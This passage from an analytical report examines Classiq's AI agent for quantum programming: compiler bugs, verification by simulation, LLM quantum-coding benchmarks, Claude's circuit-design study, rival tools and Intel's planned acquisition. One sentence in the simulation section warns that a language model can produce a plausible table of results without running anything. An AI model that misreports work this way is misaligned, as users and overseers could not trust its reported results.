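They are still valuable, as the Grover program shows. Suppose a one-round version computed the condition in a helper qubit and never cleaned up that qubit. The leftover value would spoil the interference, as in the earlier two-qubit example, and lower the chance of a correct pair from 0.781 to 0.453. A programmer who saw only the measurement results might not guess why.

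The rules also protect the values used to compute a helper. Each round of Grover's algorithm applies H gates to `x` and `y` soon after testing the condition. If a helper still held a value computed from `x` at that point, the compiler could no longer clean it up by reversing the calculation. Classiq's documentation on uncomputation includes a similar program that produces an error because it applies an H gate to a variable too early.

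But these rules don't cover the number of rounds or the meaning of the user's request, so they would allow both the program with four rounds and the one with the truncated sum. "Correct by construction" is therefore accurate only for the handling of helper qubits, and only if the compiler works properly and the programmer hasn't switched off the checks.

The word "validated" has a similar problem. The Quantum Insider's *Classiq Introduces AI Agent for Quantum Software Development* (2026) repeats the claim from April that the agent's programs are "fully validated and compilable". Classiq's documentation supports this if "validated" means the program has passed the compiler's checks. A Grover program could meet that standard whether it finds the right answer 94 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time.

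Classiq's product page goes further still, promising that users won't have to verify outputs from scratch. But when Classiq released the plugin and the Assistant in July, it advised users of the Assistant that "it's worth reviewing any program before you run it". One could reconcile the two statements by reading "from scratch" strictly, so that users still have some checking to do. This program is easier to review than a list of gates, because the user's conditions appear in a single readable line. But a reader would need to know Grover's algorithm to see whether two rounds is the right number.

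Even a perfect program may not be worth running. An ordinary computer can test all 16 pairs almost instantly, so this example is useful only for teaching. Grover's algorithm needs fewer steps than an ordinary search on large problems. To find one item among about a million, an ordinary search takes around 500,000 tests on average, while Grover's takes about 800 rounds. But if each round needed only 100 gates, the circuit would have about 80,000, and at an error rate of 0.05 percent per gate it would have practically no chance of running without an error. A laptop can usually test a million simple conditions in about a second.

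### Compiler bugs that produced wrong circuits

A program can also be right and still give a wrong circuit. On 21 June 2026, Classiq fixed two bugs of this kind.

One bug affected loops that change a number and compare it with something. Suppose `x` starts at 0, and each pass of a loop flips a qubit if `x` is 0 and then adds 1 to `x`. The flip should happen only on the first pass. But the compiler could use the value `x` had before the loop, and so treat the condition as true on every pass. After two passes, the qubit would have flipped twice and returned to its original state.

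The other bug affected conditions that control an operation on the same variable. Classiq's example is `control(q == 0, lambda: Z(q))`. The Z gate flips the sign of the amplitude for 1, but the condition allows it to act only when `q` is 0, so the statement should do nothing. The compiler could add an unwanted phase instead. Measuring the qubits straight away wouldn't reveal this, but a wrong phase can ruin an algorithm like Grover's, which works by changing signs.

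The Grover program also has comparisons inside a loop, since `power` repeats them. The bug doesn't seem to have affected it, because the run that the Library showed in May, before the fix, found a correct pair 95 percent of the time.

Classiq's release notes for 2026 describe several other cases. The fix in March comes from a separate page by Classiq (2026).

| Date of fix | What the program did | What went wrong |
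| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 March | Used the loop index to choose where to store an arithmetic result | The compiler produced an incorrect result |
| 12 July | Repeated a whole `foreach` loop with `power` | The circuit repeated each step separately, as in AABB instead of ABAB |
| 12 July | Reversed a `foreach` loop | The circuit kept the passes in their original order |
| 2 August | Rearranged a variable's qubits inside a loop or condition | The circuit was wrong, with no error message |
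| 16 August | Used a loop in a function with a helper to clean up | Automatic uncomputation left the loop out |
| 15 November | Applied the `^` operator to a function parameter or loop variable | Some gates had the wrong angles |

One of the August bugs is especially relevant to the claims made for version 1.0, because it came from the automatic cleanup that was supposed to prevent mistakes. The other was caused by programs that rearranged qubits in a particular way, and Classiq has since made the compiler reject such programs.

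All compilers have bugs, and Classiq describes its own fairly openly. Most of the listed bugs required an unusual combination of features, and the list doesn't show how many users they affected. The lack of a compiler warning matters more for people who rely on the agent because they can't write quantum programs, since they are less likely than a programmer who knows the algorithm to notice that a result looks odd.

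### Checking a program by simulation

For small programs, simulation can catch both kinds of error: a model that doesn't match the request and a circuit that doesn't match the model. The user first needs the expected answer from somewhere other than the quantum program. For the Grover request, a short piece of ordinary Python is enough:

```python
[(x, y) for x in range(4) for y in range(4)
 if x + y < 4 and (x * y) % 4 == 2]
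# gives [(1, 2), (2, 1)]
```

The Library's example similarly retests each measured pair in ordinary Python. This check would expose a circuit that dropped a digit of the sum. It wouldn't help if the agent had misunderstood the request and copied the same wrong condition into the test, so the user should write the test from the original request.

The frequencies are worth checking as well as the answers. Two rounds should give a correct pair in about 1,936 of 2,048 runs, and one round in about 1,600. The standard deviation is about 10 runs for two rounds and 19 for one, so a single batch of 2,048 runs is enough to tell the two cases apart.

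A simulator can also calculate the amplitudes directly, which reveals phase errors that may not show up in measurement counts. For this program, the amplitudes should be 11/16 for the two correct pairs and −1/16 for the rest, though reversing all the signs makes no difference.

It is also sensible to confirm that the numbers came from an actual run, because a language model can write a plausible table of results without running anything. On 27 September 2026, Classiq fixed a bug in its web interface that had interfered with verifying the job behind a result the agent reported.

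The Grover program is easy to simulate. In May, the Library's version had a limit of 15 qubits, including helpers, which means about 33,000 amplitudes at most. Each extra qubit doubles the number, so exact simulation soon becomes impossible:

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory at 8 bytes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 33,000 | 0.3 MB |
| 24 | 17 million | 134 MB |
| 35 | 34 billion | 275 GB |
| 50 | 1.1 million billion | 9 million GB |

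In its June 2026 notes, Classiq announced a simulator for up to 35 qubits that runs on an NVIDIA DGX system, a computer with several graphics processors. Classiq recommends using it to catch errors in a program's logic before paying to use a quantum computer. Customers need special permission to use the simulator. According to Classiq, it reaches 35 qubits by storing each amplitude in single precision, which takes eight bytes. Double precision would take 16 bytes, so the same memory would be enough for one qubit fewer.

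Other simulators have similar limits. NVIDIA's *CUDA-Q Circuit Simulation Backends* lists a maximum of 32 qubits in single precision for one graphics processor with 64 GB of memory. This limit is consistent with the memory required, since 32 qubits take about 34 GB and 33 would take about 69 GB.

At 35 qubits, a user can collect measurement counts but can't download the full list of amplitudes. Classiq's simulators return amplitudes for at most 24 qubits unless the user filters out some variables. Some approximate methods can handle more qubits, but they work well only for circuits with limited entanglement.

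Helper qubits count toward these limits, so a user might compile the program for the smallest width to simulate it, then compile it again for the smallest depth to run it on a quantum computer. The two circuits can use different adders and helper qubits. A successful simulation would then support the model, but it wouldn't rule out a compiler bug in the circuit that runs on the quantum computer.

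The usual way to check a program too large to simulate is to test a smaller version and then increase the size. The `VAR_SIZE` example shows the weakness of this method, because the number of rounds that works for 16 pairs is wrong for 64.

An ordinary computer can check any proposed answer to a search problem, however large the search was. If the quantum computer returns (1, 2), the user only has to add and multiply two numbers. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a bug, the wrong number of rounds, hardware errors or a problem with no solution. Checking is harder still when the result is an estimate, such as the energy of a molecule or the price of an option, because the user often has no simple way to tell a correct number from a plausible wrong one. Classiq's customers hope to use quantum computers for these kinds of problems.

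## How well language models program quantum computers, with and without Classiq's tools

When Classiq released the plugin in July 2026, it also compared its agent with other tools for the first time. It said that in its own testing, the agent "pulls ahead of general-purpose coding tools" on research, multi-step applications and implementations of published papers, and that the gap widens as the work gets harder. It didn't publish the tasks or scores, or name the other tools.

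The claim is hard to interpret because Classiq doesn't say whether the general coding agent it tested wrote Qmod or Qiskit, or whether the agent could read Classiq's public documentation. An agent writing Qmod from memory would often use outdated function names, and might do worse than Classiq's agent for that reason alone. The same agent would do better if it wrote Qiskit or could read the documentation.

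Classiq's specialists also write the benchmarks, run them continuously and use the results to improve the agent. This is a sensible way to develop software, but an agent tuned on one set of tasks will tend to do better on those tasks than on new ones.

### What published benchmarks measure

No published benchmark appears to test language models on Qmod. Existing benchmarks mostly use Qiskit, but they show what mistakes models make in quantum code, and so which of Classiq's tools might help.

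The best-known benchmark for quantum programming is Qiskit HumanEval, from 2024. Each of its roughly 150 tasks gives the language model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model completes the function, and automatic tests run the code. A harder version leaves out the import lines, so the model also has to import each tool from the right part of Qiskit.

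IBM publishes scores for its own language models, which it trained further on Qiskit. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models solved, and its score on a similar test of ordinary Python.

| Language model | Ordinary Python | Qiskit HumanEval | Harder version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite 8B (2024) | 53.7 | 44.4 | 17.9 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 62.8 | 27.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 91.5 | 49.0 | 25.2 |
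| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 77.5 | 47.0 | 32.5 |

The Qwen model solved more than nine in ten of the Python tasks but only half of the Qiskit ones, so its general programming skill didn't transfer well. Removing the import lines from the Qiskit tasks halved its score again. The required programs were the same with or without those lines, so the second drop measures how well the model knows the library, and a page of documentation could supply much of that knowledge.

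These are small language models that people can run on their own computers, and they are much weaker than the ones behind current coding agents.

*QuanBench* (Guo, Wang and Zhao, 2025) tested several general and code-specialized language models on 44 tasks, including quantum algorithms, state preparation and quantum machine learning. It graded the programs by Pass@K and process fidelity. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts passes the tests. Process fidelity measures how closely the generated circuit's behavior matches a reference circuit's, with 1 for a perfect match. Overall accuracy was below 40 percent.

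Guo and colleagues list three common kinds of failure, and Classiq's tools would help with them to different degrees:

- Outdated function names: current documentation should fix most of these, and the compiler rejects many of the rest.
- Mistakes in building the circuit: Qmod removes the need for many of the steps where these happen, such as numbering qubits and cleaning up helpers.
- Wrong algorithm logic: neither the language nor the compiler would catch an error like the wrong number of rounds in Grover's search.

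The scores from 2025 are a poor guide to what language models can do now. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (October 2026) includes models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1. Other researchers have widened the range of tasks. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026) adapts Microsoft's quantum programming exercises. It reports that *QuanBench+* (2026) sets matching tasks in Qiskit, PennyLane and Cirq, and that another benchmark, QCoder, uses problems from programming contests and takes circuit depth into account. *QEncodeBench* (2026), the closest to the Grover example in Classiq's documentation, tests whether language models can turn ordinary problems into verified oracles, the operations that mark the right answers.

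### How much documentation helps

Classiq gives the language model documents and examples instead of training it on Qmod. The best outside evidence for that choice comes from other quantum software that rarely appears in language models' training data.

*QiboAgent* (2026) tests language models on Qibo, an open-source quantum framework less widely used than Qiskit. The models did worst without documentation. Letting them search the documentation by meaning helped substantially, and a hybrid search method gave the best results for every model. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better than the others without documentation and gained little from searching by meaning, probably because its training data included Qibo's code. The paper concludes that a good search method matters more than a model's size or its earlier exposure to the software.

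Retrieving documents can also work nearly as well as extra training. *PennySynth* (2026) describes PennyCoder, a small language model with extra training on PennyLane code, which solved 44.3 percent of 264 tasks. A version that relied only on retrieved documents solved 40.2 percent.

These results support Classiq's method, but a rival may not need special tools to use it. In the Qibo test, Google's ordinary web interface reached 57 percent accuracy, about the same as the search by meaning. A general coding agent with web access could find many of Classiq's public pages, so to be useful, the company's skills would have to add something the agent couldn't easily look up.

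### Claude's designs for eight circuits

The most impressive published results come from language models that worked without Classiq's tools. In October 2026, researchers from Harvard and Anthropic gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 plain-language specifications for eight circuits (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*). They chose routines that account for much of the resources larger quantum algorithms use, with tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimization, quantum simulation and number theory.

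For each task, Claude worked in a loop:

1. Claude reads the specification and writes a Python program that generates a circuit.
2. A separate program, the evaluator, runs the circuit on sample inputs. It checks the answers, the phases, and whether the helper qubits have returned to 0.
3. If the circuit passes, the evaluator multiplies its number of Toffoli gates by the largest number of qubits in use at once. A lower score is better.
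4. Claude reads the score or the errors and revises the design.

The search follows several approaches at once and keeps the useful candidates. The score counts Toffoli gates because they are especially resource-intensive on the error-corrected quantum computers these circuits are meant for.

Some of the circuits use hundreds of qubits, far too many for a full simulation. The evaluator can still test them because they contain only operations that turn one pattern of 0s and 1s into another, possibly with a change of sign. For any single input, it only needs to track one pattern and one sign. *Claude Proposes New Quantum Circuits* (Lin, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, notes that a simulator for arbitrary quantum operations can't take this shortcut.

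The same method could test the arithmetic inside a Qmod program, such as the condition in the Grover example, but not the whole Grover circuit, because its H gates turn one pattern into many.

In seven of the eight tasks, Claude's circuits needed fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best published designs. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) reports that some improvements were tenfold or more.

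One of the seven was a decoder for Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors in data. It is part of DQI, a quantum optimization algorithm. According to the Russian news report *53 Hours on a Problem Scientists Struggled With for Years* (Antipov, 2026), the earlier design used a version of Euclid's algorithm whose steps depend on the input. This is wasteful because a quantum circuit has to include the gates for every possible branch. Claude switched to the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, which repeats similar steps a fixed number of times. After further changes, the most resource-intensive part of the decoder needed about a twelfth as many gates.

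Claude also found that the decoder was reserving too much memory. In 403 million simulations, the decoder almost never had to store more than one exceptional intermediate value, so the new circuit reserves 19 qubits for this instead of hundreds. About one run in 10,000 needs more and fails, which the task's rules allowed. The simulations would have included about 40,000 such failures, enough to measure the rate accurately.

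The eighth task was to add two points on an elliptic curve, an operation that quantum algorithms need to break some widely used encryption. The hardest part is modular inversion. For example, the inverse of 3 modulo 7 is 5, because 3 × 5 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

Ordinary computers can find such inverses with divsteps, a method Bernstein and Yang published in 2019. At each step, the method chooses between different operations. A quantum circuit can't simply erase these choices, because its steps have to be reversible, and storing them all takes a lot of qubits.

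In Claude's design, the circuit works out many of the past choices from the numbers that remain. As a simpler example, suppose one operation doubles a number and the other doubles it and adds 1. The last binary digit of the result is 0 after the first operation and 1 after the second, so the circuit doesn't need to store the choice separately. In the actual design, the circuit stores the choices that would take a lot of computation to recover.

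Claude's first rules for recovering the choices worked only on small examples. Claude then derived new algebraic relations, tested the resulting formula numerically, and proved it in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

One version of the new circuit uses 12 percent more qubits than the most compact earlier design but a seventeenth as many Toffoli gates, so its score is about 15 times better. Another version adds two points on a 256-bit curve with 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and at most 935 qubits at once.

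### How much people did, and what the evaluator missed

The search for the elliptic-curve circuit took 53 hours. Nobody intervened during the normal loop, although the researchers occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely. They also supplied the tasks, specifications, evaluator and scoring rule that the loop needed. Anthropic's description of Claude as working "largely on its own" is fair for the search, but less so for the whole project.

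The evaluator doesn't prove that a circuit is correct. For the elliptic-curve task, it ran 100,000 random inputs and accepted up to 20 failures. A circuit that failed 20 times would probably have a true failure rate below 0.03 percent. Claude's design took advantage of this allowance to use fewer gates. The Lean proof shows that 590 rounds of divsteps are enough for every input, but the circuit runs only 533 and fails on the rare inputs that need more. Lin notes that the proof doesn't cover the complete circuit or its gate count.

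The resource figures also assume error-free qubits. Each of those qubits would require many physical qubits on a real machine. The researchers didn't run the circuits on quantum hardware. Anthropic has an interest in good results for Claude, but the researchers published their circuits, test rules and code, so outsiders can check the reported scores.

### Are language models unsuited to gate-level work?

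The study is some evidence against Classiq's argument that language models should describe the calculation and leave qubit numbering, uncomputation and the reuse of helper qubits to a compiler. Claude had to do all three itself, and its designs were better than the best that human experts had published.

Some evidence also supports Classiq's side. IBM researchers Feris, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Quantum Operators with Large Language Models*, call language models "inherently blind" to unitary matrices, the tables of numbers that specify what a circuit does to every amplitude. For ten qubits, the matrix has about a million entries, so a language model can't usefully read it as text. AMD's *When "Close Enough" Isn't Enough* (2026) studies a related problem in neural networks that optimize circuits. A network that writes a circuit piece by piece builds on its own earlier output,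 so a small early error can grow.

Language models can also be wrong about what their circuits do. In an example from *Programming Quantum Circuit Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), a model chose 108 settings for a 12-qubit circuit and predicted that the resulting state would have zero energy. An independent calculation found an energy error of 0.5. Another of the model's proposals passed the same kind of check, but a reader could not have told from the explanations alone which proposal was correct.

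Both sets of results make sense given how Claude worked. It wrote Python programs with loops and functions that generated millions of gates, rather than writing the gates one by one, and so created its own higher-level description of each circuit. It could also make many attempts and get an exact report of what was wrong with each. Language models seem to do badly at gate-level work with one attempt and no feedback, but very well with a reliable evaluator and plenty of time.

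A compiler that handles the helpers correctly the first time is still useful to most Classiq customers, who don't have an evaluator written for their problem and may want a working program in minutes rather than days.

Claude made its biggest improvements in the study by changing the algorithm, for example from Euclid's method to Berlekamp-Massey. A compiler like Classiq's can't help much with that, because Classiq's engine leaves the choice of algorithm to whoever writes the program. The language model in Classiq's agent could suggest a better algorithm, but Classiq hasn't published any comparable result.

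Gu and colleagues didn't test Classiq's tools, so their study doesn't show how Claude would have done with Qmod or how large Classiq's own circuits for these tasks would be. The two approaches could also be combined, since Classiq already adds published circuits to its engine and could add designs like Claude's.

### Other searches with an evaluator

Several groups reported similar work that autumn, which makes it less likely that Claude's results depended on a lucky choice of tasks.

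In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) had Claude-based agents compete on three problems in preparing quantum simulations. The agents cut the number of SWAP gates on a 64-qubit grid by 73 percent compared with a standard method, and the number of CX gates in some eight-qubit circuits by up to 66 percent. They also found better ways to represent particles such as electrons on qubits.

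Some of these gains look smaller when compared with stronger alternatives. A simple greedy rule had already outperformed the standard SWAP method on every test case before the agents began. On the largest grid of particles, the agents' representation used 37 percent fewer resources than the usual Jordan-Wigner representation, but only 11 percent fewer than the best standard alternative.

Two other studies concern fields that Classiq named in its April announcement. In *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026), Claude designed circuits for pricing financial contracts. One used 13,661 Toffoli gates and 524 qubits, improving the combined score by a factor of 1.31 over the reference. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports that language models found error-correction circuits that matched or beat existing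 ones in several cases.

Google DeepMind used mathematical proof, a stricter test than running programs on sample inputs. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) presents the company's agents, which combine circuit design with proof. According to Kohli's *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), the agents write quantum programs in a Lean library and prove both their resource requirements and that they meet a formal specification. The agents share results through wikis and discuss ideas at organized conferences.

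The programs improved on earlier results by a factor of up to 1.4 for parallel search and 290 for quantum arithmetic. The factor was 11 for simulations relevant to fusion, 8 for photochemistry and 2.5 for drug metabolism. A proof can cover programs too large to simulate, where Classiq's users have the fewest ways to check a result. But someone still has to check that the formal specification describes the right problem.

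### Rival tools and what checks their output

Commercial tools are easier to use than these research systems, but most have much weaker checks. The table compares the systems by what the AI writes and what would catch a mistake.

| System | What the AI writes | What checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classiq's agent | A Qmod model | The compiler's rules, simulation, and the user |
| IBM's Qiskit models and MCP servers | Qiskit code | Error messages, simulation, and the user |
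| qBraid's agent | Python code in Qiskit, Cirq, PennyLane or another framework | Error messages, simulation, and the user |
| Haiqu's AgenticOS | Parts of a research project, divided among specialized agents | Human researchers |
| IonQ, Oak Ridge and NVIDIA's generator | Circuits for optimization problems | Not stated in the available report |
| Gu and colleagues' system | Python that generates a circuit | An evaluator that tests sample inputs |
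| Google DeepMind's system | A program and a proof | Lean |

IBM offers language models specialized in Qiskit and the MCP servers described earlier, which work with any agent. Only the servers are similar in function to Classiq's plugin. Both companies' tools can catch invalid code, but Classiq's compiler also checks that programs clean up their helper qubits.

IBM closed the hosted version of its Qiskit Code Assistant on 29 May 2026 and archived the extensions that connected it to two popular code editors. IBM Quantum's *Upcoming discontinuation of Qiskit Code Assistant service* attributes the closure to more users running the language models on their own computers and working with the editor tools they already had. The models are still available to download.

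IBM's closure of its hosted assistant suggests that quantum programmers prefer help inside their usual tools, which was also Classiq's reason for releasing a plugin. The closure isn't evidence that specialized models have failed, because IBM didn't mention the assistant's quality or competition from general language models in its explanation. It presumably also ended the use of IBM's MCP server for the assistant, but the servers for documentation, circuits and hardware don't depend on the assistant.

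qBraid's *Agent Mode* is probably the closest rival to Classiq's agent in what the user sees. Its agent takes a request in ordinary language, writes and runs Python code, fixes errors and analyzes the results. It asks for approval before it sends a job to a quantum computer. The main example in the documentation is again a Bell state, this time with 1,024 runs on a simulator. Since qBraid's agent writes in existing frameworks, it can use their large stock of public examples, but it has no equivalent of Qmod's rules on helper qubits.

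Haiqu's AgenticOS has a broader purpose. In *Can teams of AI agents make quantum research more reliable?*, Sandle (2026) describes it as a system that coordinates specialized agents throughout a research project, while people keep control of the assumptions, validation and decisions about experiments.

The quantum computer maker IonQ worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, NVIDIA and the University of Tennessee on a narrower tool. According to *IonQ (NYSE: IONQ) And Partners Deploy Generative AI* (Prior, 2026), the tool generates circuits for optimization problems and removes the trial and error of tuning them. The work won a best-paper award at a conference. Prior's article is written for investors and gives no scores, so it can't be used to compare the tool with Classiq's.

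A user of any of these tools could ask the agent to write its own tests, but such tests often miss errors. *QTestBench* (2026) ran tests written by language models on 119 correct and 80 wrong programs for ten Qiskit tasks. The tests scored between 0.45 and 0.60 for detecting wrong programs, where 1 would mean catching all of them. Qwen3-Coder's tests caught the most errors, while Claude Opus 4.6's were best at accepting correct programs, with a score of 0.84. Tests by current language models may be better, but a user with an important problem should still have an independent way to check the answer.

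### How to test Classiq's agent fairly

A test of Classiq's claim has to keep the language model the same and change only the tools around it. Otherwise, a better score might just mean that Classiq's agent was using a better language model. Four setups would separate most of the effects:

| Setup | Language | What the agent can read | Compiler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiskit | Qiskit | Qiskit's documentation and code library | Qiskit |
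| Basic Qmod | Qmod | Qmod's language reference | Classiq's engine |
| Qmod with Library | Qmod | The reference and the Classiq Library | Classiq's engine |
| Full plugin | Qmod | The reference, the Library and Classiq's skills | Classiq's engine |

Comparing the Qiskit setup with the full plugin would show what a customer gains overall. Comparing the three Qmod setups would show how much of that gain comes from the Library and how much from the skills. Separating the effect of the language from that of the compiler is harder, because Qmod programs need Classiq's engine. Scoring correctness and circuit size separately would roughly do this, since the language probably has more influence on correctness and the compiler on circuit size.

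Every setup should have the same limits on time, attempts and computation. The testers would also have to keep the language model's settings the same, because a difference in settings could look like a difference between tools. *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* (2026) found that low reasoning effort with short answers generally gave a better balance of accuracy and running time.

The tasks should be new, because if the Library already contains a solution, as it does for the Grover request in Classiq's documentation, the test mostly measures whether the agent can find it. Some tasks should have a ready-made Qiskit function, and some should come from the areas where Classiq has warned of incorrect programs, such as parameterized circuits and complex Hamiltonian simulation.

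To test whether the gap widens on harder tasks, the testers must decide which tasks are hard before anyone runs them. If they labeled tasks as hard because the general tool failed them, the gap would widen automatically. They would also need many tasks, because with 50 at each level of difficulty and success rates near 50 percent, chance alone could shift the measured gap by up to about 20 percentage points. Repeating the runs and giving every setup the same tasks would each reduce some of this uncertainty.

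The grader itself also needs testing. Before any agent could compete, Crichigno and Flammia required their grader to handle a case with a known answer, reject deliberately broken solutions and reproduce published results. These tests exposed a serious mistake in a draft grader, which would have accepted circuits that skipped uncomputation and therefore used half the resources of correct ones. For Classiq's Grover example, the broken programs could include one that runs four rounds, one that drops a digit of the sum and one that doesn't clean up a helper qubit.

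Finally, the testers should count gates and layers only after preparing every circuit for the same machine. They should report correctness first, because a small circuit that gives the wrong answer is useless.

Outsiders can't easily run the whole test because Classiq offers the plugin only to certain accounts, and new users need an invitation to the platform. Classiq could run it or give an independent group access. It already has the benchmarks, so it could easily start by publishing some of the tasks, with the scores and the names of the rival tools.

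## Running on any maker's hardware, and Intel's agreement to buy Classiq

Classiq calls its programs "hardware-agnostic", meaning that a user can compile the same Qmod model for different machines without rewriting it. The resulting circuits can differ a lot, even in which adder they use. To move a program to another maker's machine, the user normally recompiles the model.

The claim covers only computers that run circuits. Quantum annealers need a different kind of program because they don't run sequences of gates. They look for good solutions by letting their qubits settle into a low-energy state.

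### Machines and export formats

Classiq's platform lets users run programs on quantum computers from IBM and IonQ, and on simulators, including the NVIDIA DGX system described earlier. They can also use CUDA-Q, NVIDIA's software for combining quantum and ordinary processors. SoftBank's researchers ran Qmod circuits on a Quantinuum machine. Classiq also has an integration partnership with C12, a maker of spin qubits, according to GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases*.

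The Qmod model is more portable than the Python code that runs it. Classiq's June 2026 recap describes a `hosted=True` option for programs that tune a circuit's angles over many runs. It sends the whole loop to IonQ as one job, whereas each step used to be a separate job. On IBM's machines, Classiq's software can instead keep one session open, so a program with several steps waits in the queue only once. Someone moving from IonQ to IBM could keep the model but would have to change the code around it.

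Users can also export a finished circuit and run it without Classiq. The export formats include versions 2 and 3 of OpenQASM, a text format for listing a circuit's gates, which Qiskit and many other tools can read. Version 2 is the default, but a circuit with adjustable angles needs version 3. Classiq can also export a circuit as a LaTeX diagram for use in a paper.

In OpenQASM 3, the Bell-state circuit could look like this:

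```
OPENQASM 3.0;
include "stdgates.inc";
qubit[2] q;
bit[2] c;
h q[0];
cx q[0], q[1];
c = measure q;
```

Nothing important is lost here, because the original program also specified both gates. An export of the addition program would contain the gates of whichever adder the engine chose, but not the expression `x + y`.

### What a customer keeps after leaving Classiq

A program that can run on any maker's hardware still depends on Classiq, because the synthesis engine runs on the company's servers. A customer whose access ended would be left with the following:

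| What the customer has | What still works | What stops working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exported circuits | Running them on machines and simulators that accept the format | Compiling a larger version, or one with a different adder |
| Qmod models | Reading and editing them | Turning them into circuits |
| A copy of the Classiq Library | Studying and adapting its methods | Compiling its functions |
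| Python code around the models | Ordinary calculations | Compiling and running programs through Classiq |

The exported circuits are the most useful in the short term, but they quickly become outdated. For example, a bank might export a pricing circuit that uses five qubits for the price of a share. If the bank later wants twice as many price levels, it needs a sixth qubit and therefore a new circuit. If it buys time on a different machine, another company's transpiler can adapt the old circuit but can't change which adder it uses.

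The Qmod models hold more of the customer's work, and the customer could rewrite them in another language. Large language models should make this easier. Classiq's plugin has a skill for turning Qiskit programs into Qmod, and a general coding agent could attempt the reverse. If the customer exported the circuits before losing access, it could test the new programs by checking that they give the same results as those circuits on small inputs.

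### What portability can't fix

A program can compile for a machine that is too noisy to run it usefully. Suppose a model needs 300 two-qubit gates on a machine that connects every pair of qubits. On a sparsely connected machine, it might also need 200 SWAPs, which take three gates each, for a total of 900 gates. At an error rate of 0.1 percent per gate, the first circuit would run without an error 74 percent of the time and the second 41 percent. If the second machine's error rate were 0.5 percent, its circuit would run without an error only about 1 percent of the time.

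In March, Classiq (2026) reported that one workflow, which had taken 67 minutes from synthesis to the end of the run, took 2.5 minutes with its updated connection to CUDA-Q. The faster software saves developers a lot of time, but it doesn't make a circuit less sensitive to errors.

The other limit is the number of qubits. In 2023, Intel released Tunnel Falls, a silicon chip with 12 qubits, to university and federal research laboratories. A chip that size has room for only one of the two circuits for x² + 1 discussed earlier, the one that uses fewer qubits.

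### What Intel is buying

Intel announced on 26 October 2026 that it would acquire Classiq to create a "full-stack" quantum computing platform, with both the machines and the software. According to Evertiq's *Intel to acquire quantum software company Classiq* (2026), a summary of Intel's press release, the acquisition would give Intel Classiq's platform for automated synthesis of quantum algorithms. Intel compares this platform to the design software that freed chip engineers from laying out every circuit by hand.

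Intel has invested in quantum computing since 2015 and concentrates on silicon spin qubits, each of which stores information in a magnetic property of a single electron trapped in a silicon chip. These qubits appeal to Intel because it can make the chips with the equipment and processes it already uses for ordinary ones. It claims to be the only company that can use them to produce both qubit chips and complex low-temperature control electronics at scale. With Classiq, it plans to add quantum processors to its range of conventional chips. Liang (2026) reports in *Intel CEO sees quantum computing as third pillar* that Tan, Intel's chief executive, now regards quantum computing as a "third pillar".

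In the statements that news outlets reported, Intel based its case for the deal on Classiq's compiler and its fit with Intel's hardware, and neither company gave the AI agent as a reason. Bao's Chinese report, *Intel Announces Acquisition of Israeli Unicorn Classiq*, lists AI tools as one part of the product, along with the modeling language and design automation. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Intel agrees to buy Classiq in biggest Israeli acquisition since Mobileye*, a reporter asked Minerbi about AI, and Minerbi replied that various industries operate Classiq's quantum AI agents and called the combination "a hybrid game".

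Intel expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, and Shilov gave the same timetable on 16 November. Until then, the two companies remain independent. Approval is not guaranteed. In 2023, Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, another Israeli company, because Chinese regulators hadn't approved it in time. CTech reported that Intel owed Tower a break-up fee of $353 million.

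### The price and the investors

Intel hasn't disclosed the price. According to EconoTimes' *Intel Agrees to Acquire Classiq to Expand Its Quantum Computing Business* (2026), Bloomberg's sources put it at about $2.3 billion, Reuters couldn't verify that figure, and Intel declined to comment. Globes reported $2.2 billion, which is $2.3 billion minus the roughly $100 million in cash that it estimates Classiq still holds. In *Intel to acquire Israeli quantum startup Classiq for $2.3 billion*, Shulman (2026) writes that Intel will pay in cash and stock, but Intel hasn't confirmed this.

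By either figure, this is the largest acquisition of a quantum computing company so far. The previous record was IonQ's purchase of Oxford Ionics for about $1 billion in 2025. Classiq's last funding round valued it at $600 million, so Intel is paying nearly four times as much.

Current sales explain little of that price, and Intel is betting on a market that barely exists yet. *Intel Acquires Classiq, and Its Quantum Leadership Moves to Israel* (Mendezitsky, 2026) reports that Minerbi told reporters at a briefing that Classiq's orders this year amount to a few tens of millions of dollars. If the total is $30 million, the price is more than 75 times a year's orders.

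Tan was an early investor in Classiq. Fierce Electronics' *Classiq raises $33 million, plus quantum updates from IonQ, Rigetti and more* lists him as an individual investor in the February 2022 round, when he was executive chairman of Cadence, which makes chip-design software. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Intel buys quantum software pioneer Classiq for $2.2B* that he invested again in the $110 million round of May 2025, when he was running Intel.

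Globes calls Tan the driving force behind the acquisition. He has a stake in Classiq, so he would gain from a higher price at the expense of Intel's shareholders. He may also know Classiq better than most buyers would. The news reports don't give the size of his stake or explain how Intel's board handled the conflict of interest.

Other investors in Classiq compete with Intel. IonQ, which builds quantum computers, and AMD, which sells processors that compete with Intel's, joined Qualcomm Ventures in a later round worth tens of millions of dollars. DBTA's *Classiq Obtains Investment That Will Further Accelerate Enterprise-Scale Quantum Computing* also lists SoftBank Vision Fund 2 and CDP Venture Capital, an Italian fund, as investors. A company partly owned by several hardware makers has a good reason to treat them alike, but Classiq will no longer have that reason once Intel is its only owner.

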